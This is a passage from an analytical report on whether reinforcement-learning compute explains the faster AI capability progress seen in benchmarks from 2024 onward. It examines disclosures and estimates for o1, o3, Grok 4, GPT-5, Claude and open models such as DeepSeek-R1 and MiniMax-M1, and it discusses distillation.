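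These problems weaken the case for April, but the newer data also contain evidence that progress sped up even among non-reasoning models. GPT-4 scored 126.2 points in March 2023, and almost a year later the best non-reasoning model, Claude 3 Opus, scored 126.5. Over the following year the non-reasoning record rose by 11 points, to 137.6 for GPT-4.5, or by 9 points if GPT-4.5 is excluded. The average of 6 points a year therefore combines a year of almost no progress with a year of rapid progress, most of which came before or soon after reasoning models appeared.

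The standstill may be partly due to measurement error, since the 90% interval for GPT-4's score runs from 120.8 to 130.1. If GPT-4's true score was near the bottom of that range, progress in the year after its release was much steadier. Taken at face value, though, the scores suggest that something was improving ordinary models in 2024 as well.

RL could still have contributed to the faster progress of ordinary models. Epoch sorted the models by whether they reason at length, not by how much RL compute developers used to train them. Developers may have increased RL on ordinary models too, or trained the later ones on text written by reasoning models. Better pretraining data could also explain the faster progress, and the benchmark record can't separate these possibilities. RL is a more natural explanation for the jump in September 2024 and the rapid progress that followed than for the faster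 progress of ordinary models.

Epoch's line for reasoning models runs to June 2026, and its last months may also include an acceleration with a different cause. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was doing some of the research.

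### How far to trust the scales

The three measures that sped up lean towards mathematics and programming. Developers have deliberately worked on these subjects, which suit RL because answers are easy to check. Epoch says the acceleration may therefore be less general than its headline figures suggest. This bias supports the RL explanation, which predicts the fastest progress where checking is easy. But it also means there is less acceleration to explain, because there is little evidence of it outside easily checked tasks.

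METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the time horizons differed widely. The agents it tested did much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Newsroom America reports that in the November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. These results show that models are weaker at tasks requiring judgment, but without comparable scores from older models, they don't show whether progress on such tasks sped up in 2024.

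A second doubt concerns the size of an ECI point. Epoch says that, in theory, a gain of 10 points should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but this equal spacing comes from the formula. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a model gains 10 points by going from 50% to 73%, and another 10 by going from 73% to 88%. A different S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well and give those two steps different sizes. The ranking of the models would barely change, but claims such as "twice as fast" depend on the spacing.

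METR's original estimates show how much the choice of scale can matter. The horizon rose from 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 29.6 minutes for an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, then to 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. In minutes, the second gain is more than ten times the first. In doublings, the pace went from one every 239 days to one every 121, so progress became about twice as fast. (The estimate for Opus 4.5 is very uncertain, with an interval from about 2 to 20 hours.)

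Successive doublings of task length may not be equally hard for AI either. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of METR's tasks is for AI and compared this with how long it takes people. Difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The gain up to October 2024 was entirely within the easier range, while almost all of the later gain was above it, so correcting for difficulty would probably make the acceleration larger.

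The ECI has no outside measure of this kind to check it against. Steady progress would appear to double in speed only if a point above about 135 represented half as much improvement as a point below it. That would be a large distortion, but the benchmark scores alone can't rule it out.

The two scales could also agree because they share a flaw, which makes their agreement less reassuring. Each joins older, easier tests to newer, harder ones that are designed to tell current models apart. Much of the newer material requires many steps of reasoning. As the best models moved on to it, both scales may have started to measure something closer to what reasoning models are good at. Steady progress in general ability could then look like an acceleration on both scales. The ECI's slopes correct for tests that separate models more sharply, but only if every test follows the same curve and measures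 the same underlying ability.

WeirdML is a poor way to decide between this objection and the RL explanation because its results fit both equally well. It is one test with one format, so it has no join between old and new material, and it showed no acceleration.

One partial reply is that METR's doubling times were already shorter for recent models under its original set of tasks, so the revision didn't create the speed-up. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The horizons changed substantially, in one case by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling times never changed by more than 10%. However, the reanalysis didn't test the mix of tasks, and ErnestScribbler warns that the trend could change if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks. Nguyen and Fithian's result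 is a better reply for the time horizon, because the distortion they found would hide an acceleration rather than create one.

Finally, a record score depends on how long a model thought as well as how it was trained. Epoch's dataset lists many of the models at settings that allow long reasoning, such as o1 on "high" and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with up to 64,000 tokens of thinking. Epoch notes that heavier RL, longer reasoning and more inference compute all arrived within the same few months. The record scores don't include a version of o1 trained with RL but run without thinking, so they can't show how much of the jump came from RL and how much from thinking.

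## What closed developers have disclosed about reinforcement learning compute

Growth accounting requires a figure for each input, but outsiders have none for RL compute at the companies that set most capability records. The public evidence on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI consists mainly of two charts, a few remarks by executives and, since 2026, some totals that combine RL with other computation. The best-supported fact is that OpenAI used about ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1.

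### The o3 launch chart

During its April 2025 livestream launching o3, OpenAI showed a chart of scores on the AIME mathematics test against training compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale. The scores for o1 cover three tenfold increases in compute and those for o3 cover one more, so the finished o3 sits at ten times the compute of the finished o1. The presenters didn't explain what the compute axis measured.

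Josh You of Epoch AI gave two reasons to read the compute on OpenAI's chart of o1 and o3 as RL compute rather than total training compute. First, the earliest version of o1 on the chart, with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, scores about 25% on AIME. If pretraining alone took around 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the total would be about 10^21, roughly what Microsoft used just to fine-tune Phi-4-reasoning. A model with so little training would almost certainly fail a test that leading models struggled with until late 2024. Second, the total-compute reading would mean that OpenAI had trained many versions of o1 without most of their pretraining, which would be odd.

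The written announcement supports this. Under a heading about continuing to scale reinforcement learning, OpenAI wrote that it had retraced the path of GPT pretraining, "this time in RL", and had added "an additional order of magnitude" of training compute. Kourabi and Patel (2026) of SemiAnalysis, a chip industry analysis firm, report that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all share one base model, GPT-4o. If so, pretraining compute can't have grown tenfold between o1 and o3.

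Some readers took the claim more broadly. Maginative's *OpenAI Launches o3 and o4-mini* reported that o3 took more than ten times the training compute of o1, without limiting the comparison to the RL stage. Analysts would count a tenfold rise in total compute as an ordinary input and expect it to produce large gains, whereas a tenfold rise in a stage that began at about 1% of the total would hardly change their figures.

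The ratio is therefore fairly certain, but Josh You points out that outsiders don't know how OpenAI measures training compute for reasoning models. The axis could show FLOP or chip time, and it may or may not include rollouts that OpenAI generated and then discarded.

The chart also makes it easy to overstate how fast RL compute grew. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* describes a 10,000-fold increase, which is the full width of the chart. But the first 1,000-fold separates early versions of o1 from the finished o1, and only the last tenfold compares one released model with another. Any training run shows an enormous increase when measured from near its start, so the tenfold figure is the right one for comparing released models. The same caution applies to Ord's later estimate that RL compute had grown a million-fold by October 2025.

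### How large was RL at the start?

The best-known dollar figures for RL spending come from Dario Amodei's January 2025 essay, which appeared after DeepSeek-R1 and before Anthropic had released a reasoning model. Amodei wrote that every company was still spending little on RL, and that "Spending $1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains". He said companies were racing to raise this spending to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars, and he called the situation a "crossover point".

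DeepSeek's costs give a rough way to convert dollars into FLOP. The company pretrained DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for about $6 million, or about 5 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. At that price, $100,000 buys 5 × 10^22 FLOP and $1 million buys 5 × 10^23. RL would get fewer FLOP per dollar because it keeps chips less busy.

It is unclear whether Amodei's figures referred to real models or were round numbers chosen to make a point, and he presumably had to guess what other companies were spending. The remark is good evidence that at least one chief executive thought RL runs still cost far less than $100 million in early 2025, but weak evidence about the size of any particular run.

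Two other rough estimates of o1's RL compute are 10^23 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The first assumes that RL added 1% to pretraining compute, as in Ord's illustration, and that the base model used about 10^25 FLOP. The second is Epoch's estimate of the RL compute for DeepSeek-R1, which scored about as well as o1 on benchmarks. If o3 used ten times as much RL compute as o1, it used somewhere between 10^24 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

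This range is narrower than the evidence justifies. The lower end is based on a percentage given only as an illustration, and the upper end assumes that two companies needed similar amounts of RL to reach similar scores. Josh You warns against that assumption because developers can get good scores with very little RL by first fine-tuning on another model's reasoning, as Microsoft did. He concludes only that the RL runs for o1, and most likely o3, were smaller than the largest training runs of the time, which exceeded 10^26 FLOP.

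### Grok 4 reaches parity, on a chart without numbers

In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 4 with a video that included another chart, which showed about equal amounts of pretraining and RL compute. Ord takes this to mean that xAI had reached the point where RL adds significantly to the cost of training. If the first reasoning models had an RL share of around 1%, this was a very large change in less than a year.

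The chart came from a product launch, and the comparison could be in FLOP or in chip time. The difference matters because RL has low chip utilisation. Under Denain and Wu's main assumptions, pretraining gets roughly twice as many FLOP out of an hour of chip time as RL does. If the two used equal chip time, RL would have used about half as many FLOP as pretraining, or a third of the total.

Epoch AI put the cost of training Grok 4 at around $500 million. If half of that went to RL, xAI may have reached Amodei's "hundreds of millions" within six months of his essay. At DeepSeek's price, $250 million would buy a little over 10^26 FLOP, or about 20 to 100 times the rough range for o3. This estimate multiplies several guesses, but even if it were ten times too high, xAI would still have used more RL compute than OpenAI probably used for o3.

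xAI may have been unusual. In October 2025 Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were "probably not far off" parity but hadn't reached it. Ord had no training figures from the three companies to support this, so for Google's Gemini models in particular it is little more than an informed guess.

### GPT-5 and the danger of a circular estimate

Ord also estimated RL compute for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, by working backwards from its performance. On a programming test and a science test, o3 needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5. The gap between o1 and o3 was also threefold, and OpenAI had used ten times as much RL compute to train o3 as it had for o1. Ord therefore suggests that GPT-5 was trained with ten times as much RL compute as o3.

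This estimate of GPT-5's compute works only if a tenfold increase in RL always has the same effect and nothing else improved. If OpenAI also found better tasks or algorithms, it could have produced the same gap with less RL. The estimate is a reasonable guess, but it can't be evidence that RL compute explains GPT-5's performance, because it is based on that assumption.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) independently estimates that GPT-5 very likely used less total training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. If so, RL for GPT-5 used less compute than all of GPT-4.5's training. Epoch suggests that extra post-training had become a better use of money than extra pretraining, but that OpenAI lacked the time, test runs and high-quality data to do as much post-training on a model the size of GPT-4.5.

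In a hypothetical example from Epoch, GPT-4.5 needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. With the new methods, $2 million of post-training might give the same overall performance with only $20 million of pretraining. These round numbers are not estimates of what OpenAI spent on GPT-5, and Epoch calls the tenfold saving rough because it rests on limited data and varies by benchmark.

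If Epoch is right, GPT-5 used less total training compute than GPT-4.5, even including RL, yet it was more capable on many tasks. Growth accounting that adds all FLOP together would have to credit better methods with the entire gain and with offsetting the fall in compute. Only the split between pretraining and RL could show whether a large rise in RL compute made up for a fall in pretraining compute, and OpenAI hasn't published that split.

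### Anthropic gives totals

Anthropic has disclosed more about totals. In March 2025 it told Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. The programmer Willison (2025) reposted the message, which added that future models would be much bigger. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Anthropic's first reasoning model, so its RL must have cost less than that total, but this upper limit is dozens of times higher than Amodei's $1 million.

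Closed developers still disclosed few technical details in 2026. Anthropic didn't disclose the parameter count, architecture or training methods of Claude Opus 5, according to *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* in the AI newsletter *The Batch*. Without parameter and token counts, outsiders can't apply the counting rules that work for Phi-4-reasoning.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that in the week of 13 to 20 July, safety work took about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development, and research driven by AI took about 12%.

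These two shares divide compute by whether it was used for safety or other research, and by whether people or AI directed the work. They don't separate RL from pretraining, since either could fall into any of these categories. They also cover only one week, which could easily be atypical if a large training run started or finished around then.

The most informative statement came on 4 December 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP. Kaplan added that public estimates had typically been too high. The LessWrong user backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform* that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, clarified that the figure includes post-training and RL.

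The figure is thus an upper limit on RL compute for most Claude models of 2026, but it doesn't give RL's share. Kaplan also published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a base model predicts text that RL doesn't affect. Estimating pretraining compute from this loss and subtracting it from the total wouldn't reliably give RL compute, because the same loss can take very different amounts of compute depending on the data and algorithms, and Kaplan gives only an upper limit for the total.

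The word "most" allows for exceptions. In the discussion under backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov, who often estimates the size of AI models, pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could be among them. Nesov also reconsidered his earlier estimate that the initial training of the Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, so even a careful outside estimate may have been far off. Part of the difference could come from the numerical format, because chips perform about twice as many operations per second, or more, in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit.

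Nesov also speculates that one Opus model learned partly from a larger Mythos model. If Anthropic trained it this way and counted only the Opus model's own training, the total would omit a large part of the computation behind that model. The same accounting problem arose with Phi-4-reasoning and o3-mini.

Kaplan's ceiling is compatible with the view that RL was a large uncounted input, because RL compute could have grown enormously from its low base without making any model's total very large. A Claude model that used 5 × 10^25 FLOP for RL and slightly less for pretraining would stay under 10^26 in total, but its RL compute would be several hundred times the rough figure of 10^23 for o1.

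Kaplan's remark about outside estimates complicates the accounts, however, because overestimating training compute has the opposite effect to leaving out RL. An analyst who overestimates compute credits it with gains that came from methods. The two errors may partly cancel for Claude in 2026, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell which is larger without the underlying figures.

Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in model capabilities, but RL compute could still have played a large role. When a developer moves compute from pretraining to RL, capability rises while total compute stays the same, so anyone comparing models by total compute would count the whole gain as algorithmic progress.

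### Experiment compute

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to final training runs. The estimate combines press reports of OpenAI's total compute costs with Epoch AI's own estimates of the cost of final runs for models that OpenAI published or released between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025.

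The $5 billion total is uncertain. The reports listed $3 billion for training models and $1 billion for the "amortization" of research compute, meaning the company was spreading the cost over several years. Epoch assumed two years, which makes the full research bill $2 billion. If the cost was spread over four years, the research bill would be $4 billion, the total would be $7 billion, and final runs would account for only about 7% of it.

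The other 90% or so went to failed trials, basic research, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. It would also include any computing OpenAI did for o3 in 2024, because o3 came out just after Epoch's cut-off.

Denain and Wu based their similar estimates for MiniMax and Z.ai on documents the companies had to publish before listing in Hong Kong. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute over a year and Z.ai spent $216 million. MiniMax's share for final runs is higher in large part because of a single video model, which took about 40% of the estimated final-run spending. Without that model and its relatives, the central estimate of the final-run share falls from 23% to about 12%, close to OpenAI's. All these percentages are shares of spending. The share of FLOP used for experiments is probably somewhat lower, because experiments often leave chips idle between runs.

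Some of this experiment compute is a cost of RL. You notes that developers may need many parallel experiments to discover which problems, reward models and other techniques work. If the ratio for OpenAI as a whole also applied to RL, each dollar spent on RL in a final run would come with about nine dollars spent on other research. There is no evidence that it does, and the ratio could have been much higher in 2024, when OpenAI was still learning how to do RL at scale. Counting only the RL compute of final runs could therefore understate how much compute the change to reasoning models required.

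The undisclosed compute used for experiments is much larger than that used for RL in final training runs, but it is a less plausible explanation for the sudden acceleration in 2024 unless its growth also changed abruptly. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the company's total computing capacity, measured by electrical power, was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Capacity roughly tripled each year, with no obvious change in the growth rate.

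These figures include the chips that serve customers. OpenAI's research spending seems to have grown more slowly, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, though newer chips provide more FLOP per dollar. Even if the total grew steadily, RL experiments could have increased suddenly in 2024 if OpenAI moved many of its chips to them from other research.

Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic also spent more on research compute ($4.1 billion) than on running models for customers ($2.7 billion). The estimate again has no breakdown by training stage. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports spending of nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At DeepSeek's price, a 10^26 FLOP training run would cost about $200 million, or roughly two days of that spending. Even if RL's lower efficiency made the run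 cost several times more, it would still be a small part of the quarter's spending. Kaplan's statement about final runs therefore does not explain most of Anthropic's compute use.

METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up in Anthropic's research over the past year to AI. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that when researchers become more productive, their company has good reason to buy them more compute for testing ideas. After accounting for this growth in compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share below 50%.

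In Tadepalli's calculation, the rate of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If Anthropic's research compute grew fourfold in a year, in line with its total compute spending, that alone would multiply the rate of progress by about 1.9. The exponents are assumptions, though Tadepalli says the main result doesn't depend on this specific equation.

### What the public record contains

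The table lists the public evidence on RL compute at closed developers. The confidence notes are judgments about each figure, and the actual amount may be far below even a firm upper limit.

| Date | Model | RL compute | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o1 | Perhaps 10^23 to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, around 1% of pretraining at the lower end | Low: based on an illustration and a comparison with DeepSeek-R1 |
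| January 2025 | Unnamed models | $0.1 million to $1 million, or at most about 5 × 10^22 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP | Low: Amodei may not have meant particular models |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Less than the total training cost of "a few tens of millions of dollars" | High as a limit: Anthropic's own statement, quoted by Willison |
| April 2025 | o3 | Ten times o1 | High for the ratio: OpenAI's chart and text; low for any amount in FLOP |
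| July 2025 | Grok 4 | About equal to pretraining | Medium: xAI's chart, as read by Ord, with no published numbers |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Perhaps ten times o3 | Low: Ord inferred it from performance |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Less than the total training compute of GPT-4.5 | Medium: an estimate by Epoch AI |
| October 2025 | Best OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models | Somewhat less than pretraining | Low: a guess by Ord |
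| 2026 | Most Claude models released that year | Less than 10^26 FLOP, including pretraining | High as a limit: Kaplan, with McCandlish's clarification |

Only the o3 entry lets us measure with any confidence how much RL compute grew from one model to the next, and it covers four months at one company. The Grok 4 chart suggests that growth continued, though at a different company. An analyst who wants a yearly series for the growth-accounting formula would have to guess the values between these points.

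### Reasons for secrecy and duties to disclose

The companies' main stated reason for withholding such figures is competition. When OpenAI published its pretraining losses in November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that doing so "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Anthropic gave METR a similar reason for removing from METR's public assessment most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the information "could accelerate other AI developers".

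This concern is plausible for RL. If a company spends nine times as much on finding out what works as on the final run, a rival who learns what worked, including how much RL the model used, can save a good part of that expense. A ratio on a chart without units reveals much less, but still lets the company advertise that its method improves with scale.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring developers to disclose RL compute. A developer must notify the European Commission when a model's cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission counts RL toward that total. But the developer doesn't have to make the notification public or give a separate figure for RL. In the United States, a 2023 executive order required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

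Some proposals would have companies disclose more. In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) argues that companies could immediately publish the training compute of every model, since they already know it. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their compute among categories such as AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check these reports. But to settle how much RL contributed, companies would also have to break down the training figures by stage.

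Stock market listings may produce more data sooner. Denain and Wu call company listing documents their best source so far and expect more of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The documents from MiniMax and Z.ai gave the cost of research compute, but Denain and Wu still had to estimate the cost of the final runs for each model.

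## What open models' technical reports add up to

Developers that let anyone download their models' weights tend to publish more about training than OpenAI or Anthropic do. Their technical reports often give the chip time or the number of tokens used in each stage, so outsiders can work out how large RL was next to pretraining. DeepSeek has the most complete record. The cost of its RL and related training rose from about 5% of the cost of pretraining in January 2025 to more than 10% in December 2025. As a share of FLOP, RL was probably much smaller.

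### From chip-hours to FLOP

Developers usually report RL in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour. The conversion to FLOP is:

FLOP = GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of the chip's peak speed that goes into useful calculation. Josh You of Epoch AI used this formula for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, a reasoning model from the chipmaker Nvidia. Nvidia reported 140,000 hours of RL on its H100 chips, which can do about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. You assumed a utilisation of 30%:

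- 140,000 × 3,600 ≈ 5 × 10^8 chip-seconds
- 5 × 10^8 × 10^15 × 0.30 ≈ 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP

Nvidia developed the model from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train. RL therefore added about 0.4%.

The number of hours is the only measured figure in this calculation. Nvidia generated the rollouts in 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles an H100's speed, so the total could be as high as 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The 30% utilization figure comes from large training runs, which typically reach 30 to 40%, and Josh You warned that RL could differ. At 1 to 10%, the lower of the two ranges that Denain and Wu give for RL, the same hours would give only 5 × 10^21 to 5 × 10^22 FLOP.

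Comparing chip-hours avoids most of this uncertainty. At 30 to 40% utilisation, 4 × 10^25 FLOP takes roughly 28 to 37 million H100-hours, so Nvidia's RL stage took 0.4 to 0.5% as much chip time as the original training. The share is low mainly because training the base model took so much compute. Nvidia's RL stage took about as much chip time as DeepSeek used for R1.

### Why the first estimate for DeepSeek-R1 was too high

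DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 without saying what its RL had cost. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI estimated the compute for R1-Zero, the version trained by RL alone, from details in the first edition of the paper:

- 8,000 steps × 1,024 questions × 64 attempts ≈ 524 million rollouts
- 524 million rollouts × 4,000 tokens ≈ 2.1 trillion tokens
- 2.1 trillion tokens × 37 billion active parameters × 8 FLOP ≈ 6 × 10^23 FLOP

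Erdil's total was the usual 8 FLOP, but the breakdown was different. DeepSeek's attention design raises the compute needed for generation from 2 FLOP to 4 at this length, and the backward pass adds another 4. Erdil estimated that the reinforcement learning used about 20% as much compute as pretraining the base model, DeepSeek-V3, and cost around $1 million. The paper didn't give the number of questions or attempts per step, so Erdil took them from an earlier DeepSeek project and called them the largest source of uncertainty.

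In September 2025 *Nature* published a revised version of the paper, Guo, Yang and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). Its supplementary material gave the cost for the first time, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Training R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU-hours on H800s, a variant of the H100 with slower connections between chips. Creating fine-tuning data took another 5,000, and training R1 itself took 41,000. At $2 per GPU-hour, the total of 147,000 cost $294,000.

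These hours are too few to account for Erdil's FLOP estimate. Erdil assumed a chip speed of 1.5 × 10^15 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. At that speed, 101,000 hours would yield only 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP, even if every chip ran at its peak throughout.

The main error was in the number of rollouts, which Erdil put about a hundred times too high. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* paper gives 10,400 steps with 512 rollouts each, or 5.3 million in all. The answers grew longer during training. If they averaged 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, R1-Zero's RL took about 6 × 10^21 to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.2 to 0.4% of V3's pretraining compute.

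Erdil's dollar estimate was much closer, because a second error partly cancelled the first. Erdil assumed that RL would use the chips about as efficiently as pretraining, which reached roughly 23% of peak speed, and argued that even 5% was unrealistically low. But R1-Zero's 6 × 10^21 to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP took 101,000 chip-hours, which means the chips ran at only 1 to 2% of peak. R1-Zero used a hundredth of the rollouts Erdil assumed, but each FLOP took 10 to 20 times as much chip time, so the run cost about $200,000, a fifth of the estimate.

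So R1's training took 5.5% as many chip-hours as V3's pretraining, but well under 1% as many FLOP.

The correction also removes the support for the upper estimate of o1's RL compute, 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which was Erdil's figure for R1. Converting xAI's or Anthropic's RL spending to FLOP at the pretraining price may give far too high a figure, because R1-Zero's RL yielded 10 to 20 times fewer FLOP per dollar than V3's pretraining did. The published cost fits the range of $0.1 million to $1 million that Dario Amodei mentioned in January 2025.

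The $294,000 in DeepSeek's cost table doesn't include the company's earlier tests of its method on a smaller model with 30 billion parameters, which ran on older A100 chips.

### From MiniMax-M1 to DeepSeek-V4

*MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that the full RL run took three weeks on 512 H800s, or about 258,000 GPU-hours, and cost $534,700. Before RL, MiniMax had pretrained an existing model on another 7.5 trillion tokens. With 45.9 billion active parameters, this took about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. At the 15 to 35% utilisation that Denain and Wu assume for pretraining, it would have taken 1.7 to 3.9 million GPU-hours, so RL took 7 to 16% as much chip time as the additional pretraining. The percentage would be lower if the original pretraining were included.

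In December 2025, *DeepSeek-V3.2* put the post-training budget at more than 10% of the cost of pretraining. The paper's introduction gives this figure for post-training as a whole, but a later passage applies it to RL alone, so it is unclear whether it includes supervised fine-tuning. If DeepSeek was comparing with V3's original pretraining, 10% would be about 266,000 GPU-hours, or $530,000, almost the same as MiniMax's run. If DeepSeek also used its chips as inefficiently as it did for R1-Zero, more than 10% of the cost could still be only about 1% of the pretraining FLOP.

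*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives enough detail to calculate pretraining compute. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, three times as much as V3's. DeepSeek then used RL to train more than ten specialist models and trained a single final model to imitate them, but the report doesn't give the compute used to train the specialists.

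RL can still be a small part of training in late 2026. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model for Indian languages whose released version used 763 hours of RL on H200 chips, compared with about 17,200 hours of supervised fine-tuning and about 35,000 hours of continued pretraining. These figures exclude discarded runs and tests.

The table collects the figures. Its FLOP estimates assume a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and a utilisation of 1 to 20%, the full span of Denain and Wu's two ranges for RL.

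| Model | RL compute in chip-hours | RL compute in FLOP | Pretraining compute in FLOP | RL hours as a share of pretraining hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 5,000, including all post-training | 2 × 10^20 to 4 × 10^21 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 147,000, including R1-Zero and data creation | 5 × 10^21 to 1 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 5.5% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (2025) | 140,000 | 5 × 10^21 to 1 × 10^23 | 4 × 10^25 | 0.4 to 0.5% |
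| MiniMax-M1 (June 2025) | 258,000 | 9 × 10^21 to 2 × 10^23 | 2.1 × 10^24, plus the original run | Less than 7 to 16% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | Over 266,000, if measured against V3 | At least 1 × 10^22 to 2 × 10^23 | At least 3.5 × 10^24 | Over 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | Unknown; used to train the specialists | Unknown | 9.7 × 10^24 | Unknown |
| Indic reasoning model (October 2026) | 763 | 3 × 10^19 to 5 × 10^20 | Unknown | 2% of continued pretraining |

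### Did RL's share rise?

At DeepSeek, RL's share of cost roughly doubled in the eleven months between R1 and V3.2. These two models are the best pair to compare because they come from the same company and have the same number of active parameters.

The size of the increase depends on how one treats R1-Zero. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on examples that partly came from R1-Zero, rather than training R1-Zero further. If R1-Zero counts as research, R1 itself took only 46,000 GPU-hours, including data creation, or 1.7% of pretraining, and the share rose about sixfold by V3.2. Either increase is much slower than OpenAI's, which used ten times as much RL compute for o3 as it had for o1 four months earlier.

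The share shows no clear trend across companies. Nvidia's was far below R1's, and the Indic model's was low almost two years later. Alibaba reportedly used around 5% as much compute for post-training its Qwen models as for pretraining them. The share depends heavily on the size of the base model, so it can fall even when a developer does more RL.

The amount of training done per chip-hour also varies. MiniMax developed an RL algorithm that matched DAPO, an earlier open method, with half as many training steps in a test on a 32-billion-parameter model. MiniMax-M1 also uses a more efficient form of attention and needs about a quarter as many FLOP as R1 to generate 100,000 tokens. MiniMax's 258,000 hours therefore probably contained much more useful RL than DeepSeek's 147,000. In growth accounting, that difference counts as an improvement in methods rather than an increase in input.

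Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, suggests that developers publish the total FLOP used for RL, how they divided it between generating rollouts, updating the model and grading, and the size of the model. With those figures, outsiders wouldn't have to guess utilisation.

### Borrowing RL from another model

A developer can also make a reasoning model without running RL on it, by training it on the outputs of a model that has already gone through RL. People usually call this distillation, the new model the student, and the RL-trained model the teacher. The teacher generates answers to many problems, the developer keeps the good ones, and the student learns to predict them token by token.

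DeepSeek did this with R1 and several smaller open models. It fine-tuned each of them on 800,000 examples, going through the data two or three times. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the data needed to distill R1 at around 4 billion tokens. For a student with 32 billion parameters, two or three passes would take about 2 × 10^21 FLOP. At 30% utilisation that is under 2,200 H100-hours, or roughly 1% of the chip time that went into R1. The scores were surprisingly close:

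| Model | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (mathematics problems) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32-billion-parameter student | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 7-billion-parameter student | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5-billion-parameter student | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Distillation takes little compute because the search for good answers was already done in training the teacher, and the student learns from every token of those answers. If an analyst counted only the student's own training, RL compute would be zero and the new reasoning ability would appear to come entirely from better methods.

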